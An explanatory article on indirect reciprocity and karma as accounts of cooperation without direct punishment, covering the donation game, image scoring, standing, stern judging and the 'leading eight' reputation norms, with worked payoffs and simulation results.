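# Indirect reciprocity and karma as explanations of cooperation without direct punishment

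## What do indirect reciprocity and karma set out to explain?

Indirect reciprocity means helping or refusing people according to how they treated others. Third parties then help a person who has helped someone else, even if the recipient never returns the favor. Evolutionary biologists and economists developed the idea to explain cooperation among unrelated people who may meet only once. Karma is the belief that good and bad deeds bring matching outcomes to the doer, in this life or another. These outcomes also need not come from the person whom the deed helped or harmed.

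A driver stops on a country road and spends half an hour helping a stranger change a tyre, which spares the stranger a night in the car. The two live in different countries and will never meet again, so the stranger cannot return the favour, and nobody would fine the driver for passing by. People still stop in such cases, and they also help in laboratory games that exclude repeat meetings and reputation. *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* describes cooperation in these one-off anonymous games as low but persistent, and says it may come from concern for others or from confusion about how the game works. Some help to strangers can therefore be explained without reputation. Indirect reciprocity concerns the help that depends on what people know, or expect others to find out, about each other's conduct.

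In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (2005) write that economists and biologists study indirect reciprocity for different reasons. Economists see one-off deals between strangers, such as online auctions, replacing long-term dealings among neighbours. Biologists want to know how humans, unlike bees, ants and termites, came to cooperate so much with non-relatives.

### The donation game

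Most models of the subject start from the donation game. One player, the donor, can give another, the recipient, a benefit b at a smaller cost c to themselves. Let b = 3 and c = 1 from here on. If the donor helps, the donor ends at −1 and the recipient at 3. If the donor refuses, both end at 0. In a single encounter, the donor therefore does better by 1 if they refuse, whoever the recipient is, even though helping would give the pair a combined gain of 2.

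Suppose two people decide at the same moment whether to help each other, and helping takes 1 from the helper and gives 3 to the other person. If both help, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. If both refuse, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the refuser gets 3. Refusing therefore leaves a player 1 better off whatever the other does, with 3 instead of 2 if the other helps and 0 instead of −1 if the other refuses. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two people whose best separate choices leave both worse off than if they had helped each other.

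In biology, the payoffs are reproductive success rather than money, and the same reasoning suggests that evolution should eliminate helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys, some of which call out when they see a predator. A monkey that keeps quiet draws less attention to itself and still benefits from others' calls. Other things being equal, the silent monkeys should leave more offspring, and calling should die out.

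Family ties offer one way around this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits the biologist William Hamilton with the first mathematically grounded theory of the matter. He showed that helping a relative can spread when the cost is lower than the benefit multiplied by relatedness. With b = 3 and c = 1, relatedness has to exceed 1/3. Full siblings, at 1/2, are related closely enough, but cousins, at 1/8, are not, and the driver and the stranded stranger fall far below the threshold.

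### How help can come back

Call the person who must now decide A, the person who needs help B, and a third party C.

In direct reciprocity, A helps B because B has helped A or may do so later. Repetition can make helping worthwhile. Suppose the same two players meet again after each round with probability w, and B helps until A first refuses, then never again. If A always helps, A earns 2 a round, or 2/(1 − w) on average over the whole relationship. If A refuses, A earns 3 once and then nothing. Helping is better when 2/(1 − w) exceeds 3, which happens when w is above 1/3, or c/b. Gentler strategies can also sustain helping. The best known is Tit For Tat, which helps in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. None of these strategies is of use to the driver, because the driver's w is zero.

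In indirect reciprocity, A helps B because B helped C. Stevens and Duque (2016) distinguish this from direct reciprocity by the information A uses, which is B's reputation with third parties and not A's own experience of B. Nowak and Sigmund point out that people could, in principle, enforce cooperation without this information by refusing to help anyone after their first bad experience. But that policy hurts many innocent people, reaches the original culprit only after many rounds, and lets a single mistake destroy cooperation. To refuse the right person, A has to know something about what that person did. The simplest record, called image scoring, includes only whether someone helped.

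In paying it forward, A helps B because C helped A, whatever B has done. Sigmund (2015), in *The basis of morality*, gives the example of holding a door open for the next person after someone has held it for us. Nowak and Sigmund suggest that both paying it forward and indirect reciprocity look like misdirected gratitude, since A thanks B for something C did in the first case and for a kindness that didn't benefit A in the second.

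Paying it forward is harder to explain, because people who never help anyone receive as much help as people who always do. It can persist in short closed loops, where the help soon returns to the person who started it. When people meet at random, those who never help take over the population. Yet in many experiments, people who have just received a donation are more likely to make one.

The literature names these kinds of reciprocity inconsistently. Stevens and Duque call paying it forward "generalized reciprocity". Nowak and Sigmund call it "upstream" reciprocity and call reciprocity that works through reputation "downstream". *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund 2015) reverses these two labels.

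### Trivers, Sugden and Alexander

Darwin remarked that the praise and blame of others strongly influence people's willingness to help. The modern theory begins with the biologist Robert Trivers, whose 1971 paper on reciprocal altruism dealt mainly with pairs who trade favours. Trivers also allowed for "generalised altruism", in which the exchange of help extends beyond the original pair.

The name "indirect reciprocity" comes from another biologist, Richard Alexander, who built an account of morality on it in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987). Sigmund quotes him as holding that "moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity". People in a group constantly watch and assess one another as possible future partners. In one sequence Alexander had in mind, B helps C, A sees this and later helps B, and B then helps A. Here a good reputation mostly serves to start a direct exchange of favours.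 Later modellers removed the last step, so that no two players ever meet twice, and found that cooperation could survive without it. They also narrowed the idea. Alexander counted the success of one's group against rival groups among the rewards for helping, but few people now use the term that broadly.

A year before Alexander's book, the economist Robert Sugden had introduced the notion of "standing". A player in good standing damages that standing by refusing to help someone else in good standing, but not by refusing someone in bad standing. Sugden's wider subject was order without a designer, and the new edition of *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (Sugden, 2005) shows how conventions of property and mutual aid can grow out of ordinary dealings between people. Standing matters here because it explains how a refusal to help, which looks selfish, can uphold a rule.

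### Withholding help and paying to punish

Suppose B once refused to help C and now needs help from A. Helping would lower A's payoff by 1 and raise B's by 3. If A refuses, both stay at 0. In costly punishment, A instead gives up some of its own payoff to reduce B's. If A gives up 1 to reduce B's by 3, A ends at −1 and B at −3.

Compared with receiving help, B is 3 worse off after the refusal and 6 worse off after the punishment. The difference for A matters more to the theory, because refusing saves A money while punishing costs A money. A theory that relies on punishment therefore has to explain why anyone would volunteer to punish. In cooperation without direct punishment, a wrongdoer may lose future help, but nobody pays to harm them. This definition excludes individuals who spend money to get even, as well as courts and police, which somebody has to fund. Alexander used a looser definition,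 in which systems of indirect reciprocity included promises of punishment as well as reward.

Refusing help is not always clearly distinct from punishing. If observers think less of anyone who refuses, whoever the recipient was, then A loses some future help by refusing. Nowak and Sigmund therefore describe players who refuse the unhelpful under such a rule as punishing them at a loss to themselves. Sugden's standing is one way to remove that loss. Even where it remains, it comes from the opinion of observers, and B's payoff never drops below zero.

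The terminology is again inconsistent. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, a field experiment, uses "indirect punishment" for withholding help. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* uses the same phrase for things people do on social media, which go well beyond withholding help. It also criticises experimenters for often grouping quite different acts under "costly punishment".

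The complaint has some support. In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, researchers in four rural Colombian communities used separate games for taking from someone and for paying to reduce someone's payoff. In three of the communities, people were more likely to pay to reduce the payoffs of those with a general reputation for selfishness. They were more likely to take from those people only in the fourth, a highland site. If people use two ways of actively hurting a selfish person this differently, evidence about either is a poor guide to how they use refusal.

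### Why A might care what B did to C

A saw B refuse to help C, and now A refuses to help B. There are three candidate explanations for why B's treatment of C matters to A.

A may be responding to B's past conduct itself, treating B as someone who refused to help a person who deserved it. This explanation depends on A having information about B, because without it A would have nothing to respond to.

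Or A may help B now so that people who hear about it will think well of A and treat A better later. This is strategic reputation building, and it gives A a reason to help only if others can learn what A did.

A may also care about C's welfare, and therefore reward people who were kind to C and penalise people who were unkind to C (the altruism motive).

Although these are easy to distinguish in theory, they are hard to tell apart by observation, because any A who acts on B's reputation usually acquires a reputation by doing so. When A helps a B with a good name, an onlooker cannot be sure whether A meant to reward B or to improve A's own standing. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) start from this problem in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*.

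*How Altruistic Is Indirect Reciprocity?* (2020) contrasts concern for C with a signalling motive, in which A takes B's behaviour toward C as a sign of how B would treat A. With this motive, A is interested in C only as a source of evidence about B. The appeal to B's past conduct leaves open why A should care about conduct that didn't affect A, and the signalling motive offers one answer.

### How a behaviour evolved and what moves the person

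Explaining a behaviour can mean explaining how it became common or what goes on in the person who does it, and the two explanations can differ. In evolutionary models, strategies with higher payoffs spread through inheritance, imitation or learning, without anyone having to reason about them. The driver on the country road may have a habit of helping because it benefited the driver's ancestors, yet feel nothing but pity for the person with the flat tyre. Alexander thought such cases were common. Sigmund places him in a long and rather misanthropic line of thinkers who suspected that seemingly altruistic acts often benefit the people who perform them in the end, even if those people believe otherwise.

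The appeal to B's past conduct can be a claim about evolution or about A's mind. The evolutionary claim is that where people direct help toward helpers, those who never help do badly, so the habit of checking records can last. The claim about A's mind is that A considers whether B deserves help. The appeal to expected treatment can also be either kind of claim. People who tended to help in front of others may have received more help over their lives without ever thinking about it, and the tendency may have spread for that reason. Or A may think about it carefully, and drive past whenever the road is empty. Concern for C is different because it is itself a motive, and how it could have evolved is a separate question.

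Conduct alone seldom shows a person's motive. Nowak and Sigmund compare a selfish player who helps everybody in order to keep a high score with an altruist who helps everybody out of goodwill. The two behave identically, although their intentions are very different.

Hiding A's choice from other people removes the strategic reason to help, but reputation could still be the evolutionary cause. Engelmann and Fischbacher raise the possibility that people who help unseen are not trying to build a reputation, but are responding to a situation that triggers psychological mechanisms that evolved where reputation was crucial. For their purposes, Engelmann and Fischbacher define indirect reciprocity by what people do and leave the motive open.

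### What "karma" refers to

The word karma has at least three uses in this area, and each relates to cooperation differently. In everyday speech, when people say "what goes around comes around", they mostly mean that an unkind person will eventually suffer, without specifying how. If this happens through gossip, because neighbours hear that someone never helps and stop helping them, the saying is a folk version of indirect reciprocity.

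Designers of systems for sharing scarce resources have borrowed the word "karma" for non-tradable credits. A person earns karma credits by yielding a resource to others and spends them to obtain it later. The credit balance replaces reputation, so participants don't need to judge one another's character.

The religious belief in karma is far older than either. The Sanskrit word means "action", and Hindu, Buddhist, Jain and Sikh traditions teach that deeds have consequences for the doer, often in a later life, whether or not anyone else sees them. The traditions disagree about how this works. Buddhist teaching emphasizes the intention behind a deed, while Jain teaching treats karma as a fine kind of matter that clings to the soul. Hindu schools differ on whether a god hands out the results.

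A believer who changes a stranger's tyre on an empty road can therefore expect future good treatment even though no observer will provide it. Karma belief might thus give people a reason to help where strategic reputation building gives them none. That could be enough to motivate helping, but it does not yet explain how helping could evolve, because the believer still ends at −1 if nobody in fact returns the help.

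## How can a record of past help make it pay to help strangers?

The driver who changes a stranger's tyre ends up 1 worse off unless somebody later makes up the loss. The simplest way for that to happen is a ring in which A helps B, B helps C, C helps D, and D helps A. In each round everyone loses 1 by helping and gains 3 from being helped, although nobody helps the person who helped them.

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson modelled such rings in 1989. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) describes the two strategies that Boyd and Richerson compared. Under the upstream strategy, A keeps helping B as long as D keeps helping A, so each member passes on the help it receives. Under the downstream strategy, A keeps helping B as long as A sees B helping C. In a ring of two, both strategies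 are the same as Tit For Tat.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in a larger ring because a player who stops helping keeps receiving help for longer. Suppose A stops helping in a ring of four where the others follow the upstream strategy. B gets nothing and stops helping C in the second round, C stops in the third, and D stops only in the fourth. By then A has received 3 in each of three rounds without helping anyone. If w is again the chance of another round, helping is better for A only if w³ exceeds c/b, so w has to be above 0.69. The threshold was 1/3 for a pair, and it is about 0.89 for a ring of ten. Long rings are also harder to start. If half the population follow the strategy and rings form at random, a player in a pair has a suitable partner half the time, but a player in a ring of ten has nine suitable partners only once in 512 times.

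The downstream strategy shortens the delay, because D watches A and stops helping as soon as A does. Boyd and Richerson found it much more effective, but it is harder to carry out, since D has to see what A does for B. They concluded that help is less likely to evolve in rings than in pairs, and that it works only in rings that are fairly small, closed and long-lasting. Sigmund's explanation is that the return takes a roundabout route, so the ring can break in many places. Nowak and Sigmund attribute the problem to the lack of a record. If everyone can look up what A has done, anyone can reward A, even if B and D are gone.

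### A score for everyone

In the first of the two 1998 papers, each player has an image score, which starts at 0. A computer repeatedly picks two players at random to play the donation game, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor's score rises by one for helping and falls by one for refusing. The recipient's score doesn't change.

Each player's strategy is a single number, k. The player helps recipients whose score is at least k and refuses the rest. A player with k = 0 helps only newcomers and people who have helped at least as often as they have refused. Scores run from −5 to +5, so a player with k = −5 helps everybody and a player with k = +6 helps nobody. Nowak and Sigmund call strategies with k at or below 0 cooperative because players who use them help newcomers.

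The generation ends after a set number of pairings. Players leave offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and the offspring inherit their parent's k but not their parent's score.

A player with k = 0 decides whether to help by comparing the recipient's score with 0. The player doesn't consult their own score, predict who will help them later, or feel anything for the recipient or the people the recipient helped or refused. If helping benefits the player, it is because other players apply similar rules.

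A mechanism that needs no foresight could in principle work in other animals. Nowak and Sigmund mention Arabian babblers. The biologist Amotz Zahavi reported that these birds compete to help their group and often interfere when others try to help. This behavior would make sense if helping raised a bird's score. But keeping track of how others treat each other takes some mental ability, and Sigmund wrote in 2015 that researchers had documented only a few instances of indirect reciprocity in other species.

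### Cooperation takes over in 166 generations

Nowak and Sigmund's first simulation had 100 players, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Each generation had 125 pairings, so a player took part in 2.5 encounters on average, as donor or recipient. With so few encounters, the same two players hardly ever met twice, and a chain of help hardly ever led back to the player who began it, so neither direct reciprocity nor a ring could have kept cooperation going.

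The population began with a random mix of strategies. After 10 generations, players with k = −1 and k = 0 had become more common, but so had players with k = +2 and k = +5, who help almost nobody. By generation 20, players with k = −4, −1 and 0 dominated. By generation 150, nearly everyone had k = 0, the strictest of the cooperative strategies, and by generation 166 every other strategy had died out.

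These settings favoured cooperation, because the recipient gained ten times what the donor gave up and half of the available strategies were cooperative from the start. More encounters per generation also made cooperation more likely to win, but in runs that included mutation, only about two per lifetime were enough. A player can suffer for refusing only if it is a donor first and a recipient later, which happens a quarter of the time with two encounters.

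Once everybody has k = 0, nobody refuses anyone, even though the rule against helping low scorers remains. All players start at 0 and help the first recipient they meet, which raises their scores, so there are no low scorers to refuse.

### When only some people see

Nowak and Sigmund then dropped the assumption that everyone knew everyone's score. Instead, an average of ten randomly chosen onlookers, besides the recipient, saw each act. Each player kept a private list of scores and gave a 0 to anyone they knew nothing about. Two players could therefore hold different opinions of the same person, a complication developed much further in later models.

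Ten onlookers saw each interaction, whatever the population's size. Over ten million generations, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. Each player was a donor about ten times per generation in all three populations. Another player saw roughly five of those ten acts in the smallest population, but only one in the largest. A defector in a large population could therefore receive help from people who had not yet seen them refuse to help.

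In another set of simulations, players also took their own score into account. Some helped only if the recipient's score was high enough and their own was still below some level, on the idea that a player with a good name has no need to improve it. With full information, the most common strategy was to help recipients with a score of at least 0, but only while one's own score was below 1, and players helped in 55% of encounters. With ten onlookers, the most common strategy was to keep helping until one's own score reached 4, because many people miss any single good deed, and players helped in 57% of encounters. Other players helped if the recipient's score was high enough or their own was low, and they helped in 70% of encounters with full information and 80% with partial information. Unconditional defectors also did well there, since players who were repairing a bad score would help anybody.

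When players looked only at their own score, fewer than 0.1% of encounters led to help. A good score benefits a player only if donors check it before they help, and in this population no donor did. Players who gave help to build a reputation therefore gave something up and gained nothing from it. Concern for one's own reputation can add to cooperation, but only if some players respond to what the recipient has done.

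### How much do people need to know?

Simulations can show that cooperation sometimes wins, but not exactly when, so Nowak and Sigmund built a smaller model that they could solve with algebra. In this model, a player's score is either good or bad and depends only on what the player did the last time they were a donor. Everyone starts with a good score. Discriminators help recipients with a good score and refuse the rest, while defectors never help. In each round, a player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient. Another round follows with probability w, so a lifetime lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average.

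The important new quantity is q, the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score. Discriminators who don't know the score assume it is good. Nowak and Sigmund based this assumption on what happened when they let discriminators' initial trust evolve. The more trusting ones won, provided that discriminators made up more than c/b of the population. They compare the first act of help to an entrance fee for the club of good players.

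Suppose that nearly everyone is a discriminator, and follow a single defector. A discriminator pays c when donating and gains b when receiving, and each happens half the time, which gives (b − c)/2 per round. The defector pays nothing, but loses b whenever the donor knows about the defector's bad score. That score turns bad the first time the defector is asked to donate. By the start of round n, this has happened with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. In round n, a discriminator therefore earns more than the defector by

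½ × [bq(1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹) − c].

In the first round this equals −c/2, since the defector saves the cost of helping and nobody knows anything bad yet. In later rounds it climbs towards ½(bq − c). If q is no more than c/b, the defector stays ahead in every round, however long the players live. Discriminators can therefore hold out only if

q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, donors must know the scores of more than a third of the people they meet. Nowak and Sigmund point out that Hamilton's rule sets the same threshold for relatedness, with kinship in place of acquaintance. Unlike relatedness, the share of people whose scores donors know (q) can be high even among strangers, if people talk about each other. Sigmund repeats a colleague's remark that this kind of reciprocity requires a name, whereas direct reciprocity requires a face.

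Knowing enough people is necessary but not sufficient, because the defector's early lead has to disappear before the game ends. Weight each round by the chance that the players reach it, wⁿ⁻¹, and add up the differences. Discriminators come out ahead over a lifetime if bqw/(2 − w) > c. Written in terms of the average number of rounds, the condition is

1/(1 − w) > (bq + c)/(bq − c).

For b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5, the right-hand side is (1.5 + 1)/(1.5 − 1) = 5. The table shows the defector's first six rounds with these values.

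| Round | Chance that the defector's score is still good | Defector's average payoff | Discriminator's average payoff | Defector's total lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1/32 | 0.77 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

The defector earns less per round from the third round on, but keeps an overall lead until the sixth. Some lives in the model end before then, and others last much longer. When w is 0.8, lives last five rounds on average, and both types earn exactly 5 over a lifetime. If lives are any longer on average, discriminators do better.

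The average number of rounds needed rises steeply as q falls. It must exceed two with full information and eleven at q = 0.4, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1/3. In the simulations, the helper gives up only a tenth of what the recipient gains (b = 1, c = 0.1), so about 1.2 rounds suffice with full information. This helps to explain why cooperation could win there with so few encounters.

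When discriminators meet both conditions, they are evolutionarily stable against defectors, meaning that defectors cannot outperform them once nearly everyone is a discriminator. Discriminators draw on other people's experience, which gives them a great advantage over Tit For Tat players when everyone deals with many partners a few times each. Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin had reached much the same strategy in 1992 by letting players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma sometimes watch a partner before their first meeting. They called it Observer Tit For Tat and found that it could do at least as well as defectors even when players expected no further meetings.

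### A minimum share of discriminators

All this assumed that discriminators were already the majority. If they make up only a share x of the population, a defector loses help only when the donor is a discriminator and also knows the defector's score. The chance of that is qx instead of q. Putting qx into the lifetime condition gives the smallest share at which discriminators can hold their own:

x = c(2 − w)/(bwq).

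Below this share defectors take over, and above it they die out. Discriminators save money by refusing defectors, but each refusal gives them a bad score, which loses them help later. The formula is simple partly because the saving and the loss happen to cancel out at exactly this share.

With b = 3, c = 1, q = 0.5 and an average of ten rounds, the threshold is about 81%. Full information lowers it to 41%. Even then, a few discriminators among defectors will lose, because almost nobody will reward them for their good scores. The model is therefore much better at explaining how a habit of checking records can survive than how it could begin.

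In a small population, the number of discriminators can rise by chance for long enough to pass the threshold. The required share is low if helping takes little from the helper and everyone knows everyone's score. With b = 1, c = 0.1, full information and six rounds, it is only 14%. Chance would have little effect in a large population that needed 81%.

### Why cooperation keeps collapsing

Nowak and Sigmund reran their original simulation with 300 pairings per generation and mutation, so that one child in a thousand received a random strategy instead of its parent's. Long periods of helping now alternated endlessly with short periods of defection, whereas cooperation had become permanent in the original runs.

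The trouble starts with unconditional helpers. Where there are no defectors, everyone has a good score, so discriminators help everybody, just as unconditional helpers do. The two types do equally well, and selection favours neither. Their numbers then change only by random drift, the accidental rise and fall of traits that make no difference to success. In their 2005 review, Nowak and Sigmund note that drift can be strong in simulated populations of 50 to 100, a size modellers choose to match estimates for hunter-gatherer groups.

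Drift eventually pushes the share of discriminators below the threshold. A defector who appears at that point meets mostly people who help anyone, earns more than they do, and leaves more offspring. Defectors take over, and helping stops until discriminators become common enough to spread again. When Nowak and Sigmund left unconditional helpers out of the simulation, cooperation lasted much longer. Unconditional helpers thus undermine cooperation by helping defectors whom discriminators would have refused.

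In their second 1998 paper, they worked out a version in which everyone lives for exactly two rounds, gives and receives once in each, and knows all the scores. With b = 3 and c = 1, what happens to a few defectors depends on how many discriminators they find:

- If discriminators make up more than two thirds of the population, the defectors die out at once.
- If the share is between one half and two thirds, the defectors spread at first. But discriminators, who save the cost of helping them, gain on the unconditional helpers and eventually starve the defectors out. The population ends up with more discriminators than before.
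- If the share is below one half, the defectors take over.

Frequent invasions by defectors therefore protect cooperation in this version. Each failed invasion in the middle range raises the share of discriminators again, but during a long gap between invasions, drift can carry that share below one half. So defectors can win only if they invade rarely. This result depends on a fixed lifespan. If there is instead a constant chance of another round, the middle range disappears, and defectors either fail immediately or take over.

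Later modellers looked for ways to end the cycles. The 2005 review describes a model in which players learn more about others as they age and their circle of acquaintances grows. This produces a stable mix of discriminators and unconditional helpers that defectors cannot invade. Occasional failures to help can also stabilise the mix under some assumptions about the number of rounds, but *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites later theoretical work in which such errors prevent image scoring from sustaining cooperation. Errors matter because they leave some players with bad scores. Discriminators then refuse to help those players, and under image scoring every refusal, even a justified one, lowers the refuser's own score.

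## How should a refusal to help be judged?

Suppose B refused to help C, who had a good score, and now needs help from A. Under image scoring, A's choice has the same effect on A's score whatever B has done, so a self-interested A has no reason to look up B's record. A should help everybody if a good score brings more in later help than the 1 A gives up by helping, and nobody if it brings less. A discriminator does neither, because he helps only those with good scores.

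The biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein raised this objection in 2001. Discriminators can resist defectors, as Nowak and Sigmund showed, but they must also compete with people who help everyone. Suppose that lives are long, that everyone knows all the scores, and that a score reflects only a player's last act as a donor. A player can then expect to be a recipient about once before being a donor again. By refusing B, a discriminator saves 1 but loses a gift of 3, so an unconditional helper in the same position does better by 2.

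This loss arises only when a discriminator meets somebody with a bad score, which never happens among discriminators who make no mistakes. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd, in *A tale of two defectors* (2003), added errors, such as failing to help when one means to. Unconditional helpers then earn more than discriminators, so even without random drift they can become common enough for defectors to exploit. Panchanathan and Boyd concluded that indirect reciprocity cannot be based on image scoring once errors occur. Under Sugden's standing, which Leimar and Hammerstein had also favoured, cooperation remained evolutionarily stable.

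### Three ways to judge the same refusal

Standing removes the loss, because A can refuse B and keep a good name, which is called justified defection. In the simplest version, simple standing, donors get a bad name only if they refuse a recipient with a good name. Stern judging is stricter, because donors also get a bad name if they help a recipient with a bad name.

If B refuses to help C, who deserves help, B gets a bad name under image scoring, simple standing and stern judging. If A then refuses B, A gets a bad name under image scoring but a good one under the other two rules. When D meets A under image scoring, D refuses A and gets a bad name too, and the next donor refuses D. One offence leaves a whole line of people with bad names, although only B refused somebody who deserved help. Under simple standing or stern judging, D helps A, and only B has a bad name.

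Simple standing and stern judging differ only when someone helps a person with a bad reputation. The helper gets a good reputation under simple standing and a bad one under stern judging.

If observers approve of helping recipients with a good reputation and disapprove of refusing them, they can judge conduct towards a recipient with a bad reputation in only four ways. In one of these, called shunning, the donor gets a bad reputation whether they help or refuse.

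| Assessment rule | A's name after helping B | A's name after refusing B |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Stern judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

A short calculation shows how much depends on the last column. Let everyone be a discriminator, let g be the share of people with a good name, and let observers reach the wrong verdict with a small probability μ. Under image scoring and shunning, discriminators deserve a good name only when they have met a good recipient. The share of good names therefore settles where

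g = g(1 − μ) + (1 − g)μ,

and the solution is g = 1/2 for any μ above zero. Even if only one verdict in a thousand is wrong, half the population eventually has a bad name and half of all recipients get no help. Under simple standing and stern judging, whatever a discriminator does deserves a good name, so g = 1 − μ, or 99.9% with the same error rate.

This agrees with the ranking that *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* draws from earlier models, in which stern judging produces the most cooperation, simple standing comes close behind, and image scoring and shunning generally cannot raise it above 50%.

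### The leading eight

A social norm in these models has two parts. The action rule determines whom a donor helps, and the assessment rule determines what reputation the donor then gets. Modellers sort assessment rules by how much information they use:

- A first-order rule, such as image scoring, uses only the donor's act.
- A second-order rule also uses the recipient's reputation. Simple standing, stern judging and shunning are of this kind.
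- A third-order rule also uses the reputation that the donor had before acting.

Sugden's standing rule, as later modellers formalise it, is third-order, because donors in bad standing can regain good standing only by helping someone, not by refusing to help another person in bad standing.

In 2004 the theoretical biologists Ohtsuki and Iwasa published a search through every norm of up to third order. Donor and recipient can each be good or bad, which makes four situations. An action rule specifies whether to help or refuse in each situation, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules. An assessment rule specifies a verdict of good or bad for each act in each situation, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. Pairing them gives 16 × 256 = 4,096 norms.

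For each norm, Ohtsuki and Iwasa calculated how many people have a good reputation in the long run when everyone follows the norm but some attempts to help fail and some judgments are wrong. They then tested whether people nearly always help, and whether a rare newcomer who uses any of the other 15 action rules, but is judged by the same assessment rule, would do worse than everyone else. Eight norms passed both tests and are now known as the leading eight.

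Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list four principles that all eight share:

- Good donors help good recipients and keep their good name.
- Donors who refuse a good recipient get a bad name.
- Good donors refuse bad recipients and keep their good name.
- Bad donors regain a good name by helping a good recipient.

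Image scoring violates only the third principle. Glynatsi and colleagues call this principle "justified punishment", although the donor only withholds help. The fourth principle limits the damage from errors. Since nearly everyone has a good name, a person who gets a bad one by accident will almost certainly meet a good recipient the next time they are a donor, and can regain their good name by helping once. If they couldn't, bad names would accumulate with every accident.

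The four principles settle five of the eight verdicts in an assessment rule. They leave open how to judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps one, and a bad donor who refuses to help one. Each of these three verdicts can be good or bad, which gives eight assessment rules, and each rule has one action rule that makes it stable. The table shows where the norms differ, using researchers' labels L1 to L8.

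| Verdict when a bad donor meets a bad recipient | What the bad donor does | Norm if good donors may help bad recipients | Norm if good donors lose their name by helping bad recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only helping earns a good name | Helps | L1, standing | L2, consistent standing |
| Either act earns a good name | Refuses | L3, simple standing | L5 |
| Only refusing earns a good name | Refuses | L4 | L6, stern judging |
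| Neither act earns a good name | Refuses | L7, staying | L8, judging |

The name "staying" comes from *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017). Under this norm, observers don't judge a donor who meets a bad recipient, so the donor's reputation doesn't change.

A norm can pass Ohtsuki and Iwasa's test even if it can't spread when it starts out rare. They noted in 2007 that their search had examined only populations in which everyone uses the same action rule. A population of defectors is also stable under any of these norms, so the leading eight explain how cooperation begins no better than image scoring did.

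### Why stern judging often wins

The search doesn't show which of the eight would prevail. In *Stern-Judging*, the paper that gave the rule its name, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) made assessment rules compete by simulating 64 tribes of 64 people, each tribe with one assessment rule of up to third order. Within a tribe, people tended to copy the action rules of those who earned more. Sometimes two tribes came into conflict. The one with the higher average payoff usually won, and the loser's assessment rule shifted towards the winner's. The researchers ran the simulation 500 times for each value of b, with 10,000 generations per run, and tried several forms of conflict.

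Stern judging emerged in every version. The tribes could have evolved rules that considered the donor's own reputation, but they ended up with one that ignores it. Pacheco and colleagues attribute the rule's success to its lack of ambiguity. In every encounter, one act earns a good reputation and the other a bad one, so a donor can always lose or regain a good reputation with a single act. The economist Michihiro Kandori had proposed a closely related rule in 1992, in work on how communities enforce cooperation.

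Stern judging also penalizes unconditional helpers, whose spread ruined cooperation under image scoring. Under simple standing, they give up slightly more than discriminators because they also help the few bad recipients, but they keep their good reputations. Under stern judging, they also lose their good reputations when they help bad recipients.

The simulation is better evidence about what benefits a tribe than about why an individual observer would judge this way. Everyone in a tribe shares one rule from the start, and losing tribes adopt the winner's rule one verdict at a time, a procedure Pacheco and colleagues call artificial.

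### Other dilemmas

In the donation game, only the donor acts. When two people act at once, an observer judging one of them might also want to know what the other did. If B has a bad reputation but is now cooperating with A, should observers still excuse A for refusing to help?

*Indirect reciprocity in three types of social dilemmas* (Nakamura and Ohtsuki, 2014) examines such cases in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on a road blocked by snow. Each would rather let the other dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each does best to do whatever the other does.

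Nakamura and Ohtsuki tested 256 assessment rules that use both players' acts and the partner's reputation. Twelve sustained cooperation among discriminators in at least one of three games, but only two did so in all three. They concluded that successful norms suppress cheaters by different principles in different dilemmas. However, they tested discriminators against just three other strategies: always cooperating, never cooperating, and cooperating only with partners who have bad reputations.

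Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, searched much more widely. Their assessment rules can use both players' reputations and both players' acts, which makes 16 possible cases and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules. Combining these with the 16 action rules gives 1,048,576 norms. They calculated how often people cooperate under each norm. They also drew 1,000 sets of payoffs for each type of game to see how often each norm's action rule could resist all 15 alternatives. Two per cent of intended cooperation failed, and two per cent of verdicts were wrong.

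A group of 1,024 norms was both highly cooperative and highly stable, with a clear gap between them and the rest. In all of them, people with a good reputation cooperate with others who have a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. The norms are also "consistent", meaning that when their partner follows the action rule, people earn a good reputation by following it too and a bad one by doing anything else.

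Stern judging is consistent because discriminators help the good and refuse the bad, and only these acts earn a good name. Simple standing is inconsistent, since people who help bad recipients get as good a name as the discriminators who refuse them. Observers then cannot tell these helpers from discriminators, so those who depart from the action rule receive as much help as those who follow it. Among the leading eight, only L2 and L6 are consistent.

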